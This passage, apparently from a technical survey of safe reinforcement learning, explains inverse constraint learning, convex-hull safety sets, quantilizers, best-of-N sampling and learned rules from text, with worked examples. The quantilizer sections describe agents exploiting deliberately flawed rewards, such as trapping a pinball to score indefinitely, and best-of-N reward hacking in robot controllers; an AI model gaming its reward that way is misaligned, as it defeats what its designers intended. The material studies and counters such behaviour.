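This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner already knows r and has to infer only c′.

The proof shows that the two games have the same value if, whenever the set of candidate costs contains c, it also contains λc for every λ ≥ 0. Hugessen and colleagues call such a set a convex cone. The shorter game can't have a higher value, because the longer one includes all the shorter game's options with λ set to 1. It can't have a lower value either, because every pairing of a cost with a multiplier is already in the set as a single cost.

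In the earlier example of two bridges, the lower bridge is worth 2 and the upper 1, and the expert takes the upper. A cost of 1 on the lower bridge with a multiplier λ of 1 cancels its advantage, and so does a cost of 0.25 with a multiplier of 4. In both cases their product, c′, is 1. ICRL has to adjust λ for each cost function it considers, while the shorter game optimizes c′ directly.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this method inverse reward correction. They write the correction as Δr = −c′ and accept any Δr that makes the expert's policy optimal for r + Δr. The correction can include bonuses as well as penalties. Adding 1 to the reward for the upper bridge explains the expert's choice just as well as subtracting 1 from the reward for the lower one, although only the subtraction looks like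 a constraint.

### When the substitution works

The feasibility network in the original ICRL method breaks the scaling condition because it is a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, so the cost of a step can never exceed 1. Suppose the expert's route is worth 4 and a forbidden route, which passes through a single hazardous state once, is worth 10. The correction at that state must be at least 6. In ICRL, the multiplier can rise to 6 to provide it. Without a multiplier, the correction can't exceed 1, and the agent keeps taking the forbidden route. Yue and colleagues state the same requirement in terms of Δr, whose range must include −λc for the best λ and c.

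Hugessen and colleagues therefore need a network whose output has no fixed upper limit, which means they lose a theoretical guarantee. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, who formulated the three-level game in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), restrict costs to between −1 and 1. They proved that their algorithm finds a constraint under which the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. The agent may violate the true constraint slightly more than the expert does, but this margin shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof requires a bounded set of candidate costs, and a convex cone is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge the loss but point out that methods using deep neural networks often don't meet the conditions of such guarantees.

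Their theorem also states that any solution of the inverse reinforcement learning problem solves the ICRL problem. This part needs stronger assumptions: rewards and costs must be weighted sums of the same fixed features, with weights of any size and either sign. Inverse reinforcement learning minimises over policies in the outer problem and maximises over rewards in the inner one, while the constrained game reverses the order. Under these assumptions, swapping the two operations doesn't change the result. The assumptions don't cover a neural network whose features change as it learns.

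The same assumptions allow a useless solution, much like the reward-based cost in the proof by Gaurav and colleagues. If the weights can take any value, c′ = r is a permissible cost. The corrected reward is then zero everywhere, so every policy is equally good and c′ = r solves both games.

The theorem thus shows that the two methods can explain the expert's behaviour in the training task equally well, but not that either explanation is true.

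The substitution also assumes a single multiplier. Kim and colleagues learn one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks, and each task has its own multiplier. Suppose two tasks both allow some risk. The risky act is worth 10 in the first task and 6 in the second, and the safe act is worth 4 in both. To make the agent indifferent between the acts, the correction must subtract 6 from the value of the risky act in the first task and 2 in the second. A single correction of 6 would rule out all risk in the second task, and a correction of 2 would make the agent always take the risk in the first. Kim and colleagues note that this scaling is why simply applying inverse reinforcement learning to the pooled demonstrations isn't enough. A hard constraint avoids this conflict, since any correction above 6 rules out the risky act in both tasks.

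### Stabilising the learned correction

Removing the multiplier simplifies the game but also removes some features of ICRL that may help training. The classifier kept costs positive and bounded, and the Lagrangian algorithm estimated future reward and future cost separately. Hugessen and colleagues looked for other ways to get these benefits.

Their basic version, IRL-Base, clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the reward using its recent average and variance. The lower limit means the correction can only discourage behaviour, not reward the agent for imitating the expert. Clipping technically breaks the scaling condition again, though rescaling the reward should limit how large a cost the agent needs. Clipping can also stall learning, because when the network's output is outside the permitted range, small changes to the network don't affect the clipped cost and so provide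 no information about which way to adjust it.

The full version, IRL-Plus, replaces clipping with a penalty on costs assigned to the expert. The cost network minimises

(expert's average cost) − (agent's average cost) + 0.1 × (average squared cost on the expert's steps)

The first two terms lower the cost where the expert goes and raise it where the agent goes. The last term keeps costs close to zero on the demonstrations, on the assumption that the expert is safe. Unlike ICRL's regulariser, which also applies to the agent's paths, this term doesn't limit the cost where the expert doesn't go. The network's output layer also shrinks negative values, which discourages negative costs without a hard cutoff.

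A simplified calculation shows how the penalty behaves. Suppose the network could set the cost of each state independently, and a state accounts for a share a of the expert's steps and a share b of the agent's. When the agent visits it at least as often as the expert, the best cost for that state is

c′ = 5(b − a) / a

If the expert and the agent visit a state equally often, its cost is zero. If the agent visits twice as often, the cost is 5. If the expert never visits, the cost keeps rising for as long as the agent does. A weakness of the formula is that a state can acquire a cost merely because the agent visits it more often than the expert does, even though the expert's visits suggest that it is safe.

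IRL-Plus also has two networks, called critics, that estimate what an action will lead to. One estimates the total future reward and the other the total future cost, and IRL-Plus subtracts the second estimate from the first. This is valid because the expected total of a difference equals the difference of the expected totals. A single critic would have to estimate the reward minus the learned cost, a target that moves every time the cost network changes. The agent first trains for 500,000 steps without the cost critic.

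The remaining change addresses behavior learned early in training. The true reward is available from the start, while the learned cost is still changing, so the policy may first learn to ignore the constraint. Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to adapt during training. Hugessen and colleagues therefore periodically reset the last layer of the network. When they combined resets with separate critics, they reset the cost critic but not the reward critic, because the true reward never changes.

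IRL-Plus therefore still keeps the reward and the learned cost separate inside the algorithm, but it removes the multiplier and the constrained optimisation that adjusts it.

### Tests against constrained methods

Hugessen and colleagues used five tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, all in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. Most of the hidden constraints limit the robot's position along one axis. They ran each method five times on each task, with a different random seed each time. They trained their own versions for 5 million steps per run.

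The evaluation uses two measures, each averaged over the last 50 test episodes. Feasible reward is the reward a robot earns before its first violation. The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation, so an episode with a single violating step counts the same as one spent entirely in violation.

The comparison methods were MECL (the benchmark's version of ICRL) and GACL (its version of GAIL-Constraint). GACL already adds the constraint to the reward, so it is an older example of the same general approach. Four statistics summarize the results across tasks: the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half, and the average shortfall from a target level.

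| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Lower, significant on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Base against GACL | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| IRL-Plus against MECL | Higher, significant on all four | Lower, significant on three of four |
| IRL-Plus against GACL | Higher, significant except on the median | Lower, significant except on the median |

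Even the basic version, with no multiplier and none of the later changes, did at least as well as MECL overall. Most of the further improvement came from replacing clipping with the penalty on expert data. This significantly raised feasible reward on three of the four statistics, with the largest effect on Walker, and increased violations slightly but not significantly. Separate critics and resets didn't help individually, but together they produced a small overall gain, more noticeable on HalfCheetah and Inverted Pendulum.

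The results for individual tasks are less clear, because runs of the same method often differed greatly. In three of the five tasks, at least one version of inverse reinforcement learning earned clearly higher feasible reward than MECL, with a comparable violation rate. In the other two, the uncertainty ranges overlapped on both measures. Choosing the best of five versions for each task after seeing the results also makes the approach look better than it is. Hugessen and colleagues name the high variance as a priority for future work.

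They also tested demonstrations that weren't all safe. Earlier work had suggested that constrained methods cope better with these than inverse reinforcement learning does. On HalfCheetah, they used sets of demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained at least one violation. GACL earned no feasible reward with any of the three sets. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL with all three, though the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. Both methods kept their violation rates near zero.

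That removes one apparent advantage of the constrained method, at least on this robot. It doesn't show that either method can learn safety from mostly unsafe behaviour. A single violation makes a demonstration count as unsafe, so even when 80 per cent of the demonstrations are unsafe, most of the steps in the set could be permitted.

The methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. MECL and GACL trained their policies with PPO, while Hugessen and colleagues used SAC, an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience. To separate the algorithm's effect from the multiplier's, they tried to build a version of ICRL with SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, and none worked consistently across the tasks.

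This failure could mean that the three-level game is hard to train, which would support their argument. But Kim and colleagues got a similar method to work with SAC, using extra techniques that Hugessen and colleagues left out, such as alternating cost learning with direct imitation of the expert. MECL also lacked the new penalty and the resets. The experiments therefore show that a method without a multiplier can compete with ICRL, and Hugessen and colleagues say they do not conclude that it is always better.

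The simpler method is easier to tune. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the cost network's learning rate for each task, choosing between two values, whereas earlier ICRL methods had many environment-specific settings. Researchers could also directly apply existing work on inverse reinforcement learning, including methods that learn entirely from recorded data.

### Turning the correction back into a constraint

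Hugessen and colleagues argue that the c′ learned as part of the reward equals the function ICRL would learn, up to a constant factor. In a new task, one could therefore treat c′ as a cost rather than as part of the reward, set a budget for it and learn a new multiplier to correct its scale. They conclude that the simpler method is no less transferable than ICRL.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Many different costs can explain the same expert's behaviour, and two training runs may learn different ones, so equivalent games don't guarantee equivalent learned functions. The experiments measured behaviour only in the training tasks and didn't compare the learned costs with the true ones.

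Liu and colleagues also object that recovering c from the corrected reward requires the best λ, and that finding it amounts to solving the original constrained problem. They doubt that this would be any easier than learning the constraint directly.

The objection has little force for a hard constraint. If c′ is six times the true cost, it is zero in the same places, so a budget of zero forbids the same acts. But the scale matters when the constraint is soft. A true budget of 0.3 becomes 1.8 when measured with c′, and someone who doesn't know the factor of six can't make the conversion. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem when learning from a single task by using the expert's average learned cost as the budget. But IRL-Plus is designed to push that average towards zero, so the resulting budget could be much stricter than the one the expert followed.

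A more recent proposal would keep the learned reward as the reusable safety component. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the important separation is between the reward model and the policy. When safety training directly changes a policy's parameters, the result is hard to inspect, correct or reuse in another system. They would instead learn a reward model from expert data without also training an agent. Automated tests would check the model for errors, and people would review the corrections before the model was reused.

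This partly answers the worry that a requirement hidden in a reward is hard to check. People could examine the reward model directly, although it still wouldn't contain a stated limit comparable to a budget. Malomgré and Simoens mainly suggest adding the model's output to the original reward in a form that guides exploration without changing which policy is best in the long run. If the best policy for the original reward is unsafe, it therefore remains the best. For such cases they propose a hard penalty instead, but they have not yet tested the full system.

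## Staying close to behaviour known to be safe

Cost functions and reward corrections are both meant to capture what a safe expert was avoiding, but an agent may not need to know this to act safely. If a group of drivers is safe, an agent that drives enough like them is safe too, whatever rule they were following. The simplest approach is imitation, where the agent copies a demonstrator outright. However, an imitator can't do a task that nobody demonstrated, so several methods let the agent depart from the demonstrations by a limited amount. Some of these methods have a proven limit on how much harm the departure can do.

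### Averages of safe policies

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider drivers who share the same safety rules but want different things. One is turning left, another is turning right, and some like to go faster than others. ICRL would need to know what each driver was trying to achieve. Their method, CoCoRL, does not, and the drivers need not be skilled as long as they are safe. It has four steps:

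1. Designers choose features of each moment that might matter for safety, such as whether the car is speeding. Each demonstrator's policy then becomes a list of numbers, the expected total of each feature over a trip.
2. The method treats each list as a point and takes the convex hull of the points, which contains every weighted average of them. For three points on a flat surface, the hull is a triangle.
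3. It writes each edge of the hull as a linear inequality, which has the same form as a cost function with a budget.
4. A standard constrained algorithm maximises any new reward subject to those inequalities.

Step 3 produces cost functions, but they describe the limits of what the demonstrators did rather than what is dangerous. The number of cost functions can differ from the number of real constraints.

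The hull is safe because an average of numbers below a limit is also below the limit. Suppose the true cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that nobody knows. If a policy's feature totals are an average of the demonstrators' totals, with shares w₁ to w_k that add up to 1, its cost C is the same average of their costs:

C = w₁C₁ + … + w_kC_k ≤ w₁d + … + w_kd = d

Every demonstrator's cost is within the budget d, so C is too. The argument holds for any number of constraints and doesn't require knowing the weights or the budgets.

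In a hypothetical driving example, the two features are the average number of seconds per trip that a car spends speeding and the average number it spends too close to the car in front. The hidden cost is 1 per second of speeding and 3 per second of driving too close, with a budget of 18. Drivers A, B and C supply the demonstrations.

| Policy | Seconds speeding | Seconds too close | Hidden cost | Inside the hull? |
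|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Driver B | 10 | 1 | 13 | Yes |
| Driver C | 2 | 5 | 17 | Yes |
| Moderate | 5 | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Reckless | 10 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Brisk | 8 | 3 | 17 | No |
| Spotless | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A policy is in the triangle if it spends at least 2 seconds speeding and at least 1 second too close, and if its speeding seconds plus twice its close seconds total at most 12. The moderate policy meets all three conditions. It is a weighted average of 37.5 per cent A, 37.5 per cent B and 25 per cent C, and its cost of 11 is the same weighted average of their costs, 5, 13 and 17. The reckless policy stays within the drivers' range on each feature separately, but it combines the worst of B and C, and the hull correctly excludes it.

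The hull excludes some safe policies, as the last two rows show. The brisk policy is within the hidden budget, and the spotless one has no cost. CoCoRL has no information that speeding is bad, so it cannot rule out a hidden rule that requires two seconds of speeding per trip, perhaps to keep up with traffic. Designers who knew that the features could only add cost could also permit any policy that is lower on every feature than one in the hull, but the method does not assume this knowledge.

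Without such knowledge, no set of policies larger than the hull is certain to be safe. Lindner and colleagues proved that for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints forbids that policy and is still consistent with all the demonstrations. If the demonstrators are also optimal, and a mild further condition holds, one can identify some policies that must be unsafe. It remains unknown whether the other policies outside the hull are safe.

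### Choosing the features

The proof depends on the cost being a weighted sum of the chosen features. Suppose one driver speeds only on empty roads and another gets too close only in slow traffic. A new policy that does both at once, for half as long as each driver, has feature totals halfway between theirs, so it is inside the hull. If the real danger is speeding while too close, the policy is unsafe and the proof doesn't apply. Adding "speeding while too close" as a third feature puts the policy outside the hull, since both drivers score zero on it, but someone has to identify that feature beforehand.

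In a small environment with finitely many states, designers can avoid the problem by using counts of how often the agent takes each action in each state as the features, because every possible cost is a weighted sum of those counts. The hull then permits only mixtures of what the demonstrators did, and it needs many more demonstrations to cover the safe policies. In a simplified test with a single state, the number of demonstrations needed rose with the number of features but hardly rose with the number of constraints.

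The feature totals also have to be accurate, but people supply only a limited number of recordings. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. With four features, four constraints, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula requires roughly 20,000 trips from each demonstrator for 95 per cent confidence that no cost exceeds its budget by more than 0.1. A stricter alternative keeps only the policies that would be inside the hull for every plausible value of the totals. If the totals are very uncertain, there may be no such policies.

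### Gridworld and driving experiments

The first experiments used a 10-by-10 grid with 20 rewarding goal cells. Four constraints limited how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL. The first inferred a reward for each demonstrator and added the average to the new task's reward. The second inferred a separate reward for each demonstrator and a penalty shared by all of them. The third was given the true rewards and inferred only the penalty. They also compared CoCoRL with idealised imitation, which kept a perfect copy of each demonstrator's policy and chose the one that earned the most on the new reward.

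All the methods were tested in the original setting, with new goals, and in a grid without the random actions that the agent had taken 20 per cent of the time in training. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL was consistently safe in all three settings and approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. According to the main results, none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, but an appendix plot for the original setting shows that two of the three eventually became safe, though with poor reward. The third, which knew the true rewards, earned a high reward but remained unsafe.

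A fixed reward can't make an agent mix actions in the exact proportion that a soft constraint may require. Lindner and colleagues prove this for a case where the agent may take each of two actions at most half the time.

Idealised imitation matched CoCoRL exactly in the original setting and with new goals. With these features the reward is also a weighted sum, which always reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner. Each corner is a demonstrator, so CoCoRL could do no better than the best demonstration in these two settings. When the slipping stopped, the copied policies led to different cells and broke the constraints. CoCoRL limits visits to cells directly, so it found new policies that stayed within the limits.

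The second set of experiments used a simulated four-way intersection. The hidden constraints set limits of 0.2 for speeding, 0.2 for driving too close to other vehicles, 0.1 for leaving the road and 0.05 for collisions. The last limit roughly means that collisions could take up at most 5 per cent of steps. Controllers with different destinations and preferences generated the synthetic demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. In another, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers and the agent drove among aggressive ones.

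CoCoRL's policies were safe in every setting, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high reward. Crashes also lowered reward, and IRL usually avoided them, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances. It did even worse when its penalty was transferred to a new task. Idealised imitation beat CoCoRL in the original setting, but it could not drive straight after seeing only turns and was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

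Two details make the driving result less impressive. When the optimiser could not find a policy inside the hull, the car fell back on standing still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward, so some of the good safety record comes from not driving. The designers had also restricted the features to the four kinds of unsafe event, which relied on already knowing that the direction of travel has nothing to do with safety. Had they included direction, every demonstrator would have scored zero for going straight, and the hull would have forbidden it. Lindner and colleagues say the method works with the full list of features but needs more varied demonstrations to learn that the extra features are harmless.

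### Quantilizers

Another approach needs no features, only a trusted source of actions and a way to rank them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). In her example, a program built to make money on the stock market by picking the plan with the highest expected profit could choose one that also crashes the market. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a human trader might choose, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks the plans by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of those at random.

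Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If p(a) is the base probability of plan a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability and c(a) is a cost that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (base cost)/q

This holds for every non-negative cost function, including ones nobody has thought of. With a base cost of 0.001 and q = 0.05, the expected cost is at most 0.02.

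For example, suppose the base consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which is a disaster with a cost of 1. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 50. If the disaster is among them, the chance of picking it is 1 in 50, which equals the bound. Otherwise the chance is zero. An agent that maximises profit would pick the disaster every time if it were the most profitable plan. Quantilizing is also the most profitable strategy when no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base, because it gives the top plans as much probability as that cap allows.

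The bound is low only if the base risk is very low. If traders cause a disaster once in 1,000 plans, a quantilizer based on their plans with q = 0.05 could cause one in 50. Getting the risk down to one in a million would require a base risk of one in 20 million, which recordings can hardly establish. Even if 1,000 recorded plans contain no disaster, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, which gives a bound of 6 per cent.

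### What the bound assumes

The cost must never be negative, because hidden benefits could then cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of ordinary plans do hidden good worth 10 and the other half do hidden harm of 10. Their average cost is zero, but the most profitable 5 per cent might all be harmful. MIRI names this as a weakness of quantilizers, which can do badly when ordinary actions have very good or very bad consequences.

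Carey (2019) worked out when quantilizing is the right choice in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He splits true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' average performance by no more than a fixed amount. If hidden gains are limited but hidden losses are not, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If losses are limited but gains are not, either copying the demonstrators or maximising the stated reward has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only copying has a guarantee. In a blog post, *When to use quantilization*, he suggests that this last case best describes a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions could have very large effects, good or bad.

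Even in the favourable case, the right q depends on the base through k, which nobody has measured. Suppose hidden effects are never beneficial and the stated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top-scoring fraction q then has an average reward of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed performance is 1 − q/2 − k/q. With k = 0.001, this peaks at 0.955 when q is about 0.045, compared with 0.499 for copying the base (q = 1). With k at 0.5 or above, copying is best.

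An agent loses the guarantee if it mixes reward and imitation in the more usual way, by subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the reward and taking whichever action scores highest. Such an agent may take the same action every time. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the agent's probability of taking it is higher than any multiple of the base probability.

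Repeated decisions weaken the bound as well. With q = 0.05 for each of two decisions, a given pair of actions can become 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely. If only one pair causes harm, and the base produces it with probability 0.001, the risk can rise to 0.4. Quantilizing the two decisions as one plan keeps the factor at 20, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. The factor also stays at 20 if costs add up from one decision to the next. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential problems under roughly this assumption, and shows that the time needed to compute the resulting policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

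### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One agent had to drive a car over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right, and another had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third played video pinball, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations of these tasks, respectively. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction and trained a network to imitate them.

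Agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these agents. A quantilizer did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee is for exact sampling from the top fraction, which a trained network only approximates. A small q also leaves little to learn from, since 1 per cent of 380 games is about four.

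Developers of language models already use a close relative of quantilizers called best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A response can be chosen only if one of the N draws produced it, so the method makes no response more than N times as likely as in a single draw. With N = 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 has the same cap. Quantilizers are therefore more practical for language models than GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* (last edited in 2024) suggests when it describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

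However, the cap loosens as N grows, which weakens the protection against errors in the learned reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-N whose ideal form is essentially a quantilizer, since it samples from the original model but accepts only responses with a learned reward above a threshold. A separate setting controls how far the result can move from the original model, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the limit.

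A related kind of caution has helped robots only modestly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drew 75 candidate actions from a robot's controller, scored them for task performance and safety, and chose among them at random with a preference for high scores. Without this selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of its tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when the preference for high scores was very weak. No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every kind of scoring error.

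### Shaping action values with demonstrations

SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, keeps the agent close to the demonstrations state by state, but has no comparable bound. It learns action values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action and then following the current policy. A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state came from the demonstrations. The agent learns mostly from the task reward where φ is high, and mostly from a penalty equal to the natural logarithm of φ where it is low. This penalty is about −0.1 at φ = 0.9 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01.

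The method also caps the values in unfamiliar states. It finds a similar state in the demonstrations and looks up the value of what the person did there. If the agent's estimate is higher, training lowers it, so a shortcut through unfamiliar states shouldn't look better than the closest demonstrated behaviour. Because action values include future outcomes, an agent that has strayed gets credit for actions that lead back to familiar states, so one doubtful step doesn't rule out a whole path, as it can in ICRL.

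The penalty is similar to a learned cost, but it measures how unfamiliar a state is, so a harmless state that nobody visited gets the same penalty as a dangerous one.

On the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SafeQIL cut costs by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the same algorithm without any safety measure. The human demonstrators incurred no costs, which SafeQIL did not match in any task. Papadopoulos and Vouros also trained an agent only to imitate the demonstrators, ignoring the task reward. SafeQIL had lower average costs than this agent in all four tasks, but obtained less reward in three of them.

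To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time on the goal task. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34.2 ± 2.7 |
| No cap on values | 4.3 ± 4.4 | 29.0 ± 14.0 |
| Cap not matched to a similar state | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 19.1 |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 45.0 ± 5.0 |
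| No extra training on the demonstrations | −3.7 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 3.8 |

Removing the penalty increased the cost most. Removing the cap, the most distinctive part of the method, lowered the average cost but made the results vary more between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros keep the cap for consistency, but three runs are weak evidence even for that benefit.

Expanding the set from 40 demonstrations to 80, 160 and 320 generally worsened the balance between reward and cost for SafeQIL and the ICRL methods. With 320, SafeQIL's cost plus one standard deviation was slightly above that of the agent with no safety measure. The SafeQIL paper's explanation is that people change their habits between recording sessions, so the larger sets contain conflicting actions for similar states, and the cap then depends on which demonstration the method retrieves. The paper does not test this explanation directly.

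CoCoRL should not have this problem because it compares whole policies, so two safe drivers who handle the same junction differently give it two points. With exact feature totals, adding a safe demonstrator can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. However, an unsafe demonstrator also enlarges the hull, and CoCoRL has no way to detect the mistake. If the reckless driver from the earlier example joined A, B and C, the hull would include reckless driving.

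## Rules, human intervention and limits on side effects

CoCoRL learns about safety only from what the demonstrators did. People usually know more about safety than their demonstrations show. They can also write down a rule, stop a dangerous action just before it happens, or ask the agent to leave its surroundings mostly unchanged.

### Rules in plain language

A Lagrangian algorithm needs a cost for every step, which a written rule such as "Do not touch lava" does not provide. An early system for rules in ordinary language, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020), assumes that each sentence corresponds to a specific cost function. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out to replace hand-written cost functions with a trained translator called TTCT.

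Some of the rules TTCT handles depend on what the agent has already done. In one, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, and must not die. The agent can survive a step on grass at the start, but after six steps on lava it has only 2 points left and the same step would kill it. A cost based on the current position alone cannot express this rule, so TTCT takes the whole trajectory so far as input.

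One neural network converts the trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for the sentence. Training on pairs in which the trajectory breaks the rule makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for others. It also separates the step where the violation happens from earlier steps. Once trained, TTCT assigns a cost of 1 when the similarity passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a further layer assigns smaller costs to steps that bring a violation closer. Under the health-point rule, for example, steps on lava received higher costs than steps on grass, and costs rose as the points ran out.

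In a test, TTCT detected 98 per cent of violations, but 19 per cent of its alarms were false. Dong and colleagues then used it to train agents on a grid with lava, water and grass and on a robot navigation task, with more than 200 rules in total. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule. They ran each of three constrained algorithms once with TTCT's costs and once with the true costs.

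Agents trained on TTCT's costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true costs, with all three algorithms and on both tasks. The violation rate was up to four times lower, and rewards were similar. The true cost is zero until a violation occurs, so it gives the agent little information about which earlier steps led to the violation. When Dong and colleagues removed the layer that assigns costs to those earlier steps, the results were close to those with the true cost. TTCT's advantage therefore seems to come from the timing of its costs, not from interpreting the rules more accurately.

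The translator trained on the grid also supplied costs, without further training, in LavaWall, a grid divided by a randomly placed wall of lava with one gap. Agents trained there had a violation rate comparable to that of agents given the true cost. But lava was already one of the original hazards, so the test involved a new layout more than a new kind of hazard.

TTCT also still needs hand-written checks. To produce the training pairs, Dong and colleagues wrote a program that examined random trajectories and described them with fixed sentence templates. Users don't have to write a cost function for each new sentence, as long as it expresses a kind of rule that the program covers. A rule such as "Do not alarm other drivers" would need a program that can detect when drivers are alarmed.

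### Rules with missing numbers

Sometimes a designer knows the form of a rule but not the numbers in it. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, have the designer write a template in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. The template for a running robot might be "the speed never exceeds u", with u unknown. Starting from ten safe and ten unsafe trajectories, the method repeats four steps:

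1. Find the values for the missing numbers that best separate the safe trajectories from the unsafe ones.
2. Train an agent with the Lagrangian method, using a cost of 1 for each step that breaks the completed rule and a budget of zero.
3. Ask an expert to label 50 of the agent's trajectories as safe or unsafe.
4. Stop if enough of them are safe (90 per cent in two tasks and 75 per cent in the third). Otherwise, add the new labels to the data and start again.

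Step 1 counts the trajectories on the wrong side of the rule and ignores how far they are past the limit. Any speed limit between the fastest safe trajectory and the slowest unsafe one therefore scores equally well. This would explain how the method could learn a limit of 3.35 for the HalfCheetah, when the true limit was 3.21, and still classify every labelled trajectory correctly.

The table gives average reward, then average cost per episode, at the end of three training runs.

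| Task | Missing numbers | No rule | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two boundaries | 2 | 111.3 / 390.3 | 54.9 / 1.4 | 57.0 / 8.4 |
| Reach a goal among eight hazards | 16 | 28.2 / 48.8 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 16.5 / 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1 | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 | 2,115 / 0.6 |

The method worked well with one or two missing numbers, but with 16 it only halved the cost. The hazards in that task are circles with a radius of 0.4. The method placed the centre of one about 0.6 from its true position, so the learned circle covered only about a seventh of the real hazard. Each agent's training costs came from its own version of the rule, so the last column may not be an exact count of true violations.

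The three tasks needed about 450, 850 and 300 labels on average. A script with access to the true rule supplied them, so they contained no mistakes. The method also cannot learn a hazard that the template cannot express. The circle template has only a left and a right boundary, so if there were also a pit in the middle, no choice of two numbers would fit the labels. The designer could at least tell from the poor fit that something was missing. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, used an evolutionary search to find the formulas as well, but demonstrated it only in grid worlds.

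### Learning rules for language models

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour in text. One of their bad examples is a reply that gets a fact wrong and insults the user.

The paper describes its constraints as being in natural language, but the constraint learned in its experiment is a table of probabilities. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid of rooms and reads messages such as "You are in room (2, 1)". The table gives the probability of a violation for each move from each room. One room is dangerous at first, and a second becomes dangerous during training.

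Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, for the same task. With the learned constraint, it never entered a dangerous room but reached the goal in only 20 per cent of trials. With a hand-written constraint, it succeeded in 90 per cent, with 0.08 violations per episode before the map changed and 0.04 after. An agent that rarely gets anywhere can easily avoid dangerous rooms, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the learned constraint is good. The researchers already knew about the second dangerous room and generated new good and bad examples from the updated map, so the agent didn't discover the danger on its own.

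Developers of large language models write rules in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents a document that the company uses to train its Claude models. Most of the document explains the reasons for acting in certain ways, but it also sets a few firm rules, similar to hard constraints, for cases where the stakes are especially high. The explained principles can apply to situations that nobody foresaw, but it is harder to check whether a model has followed them than whether it has stayed under a numerical limit.

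### Shields

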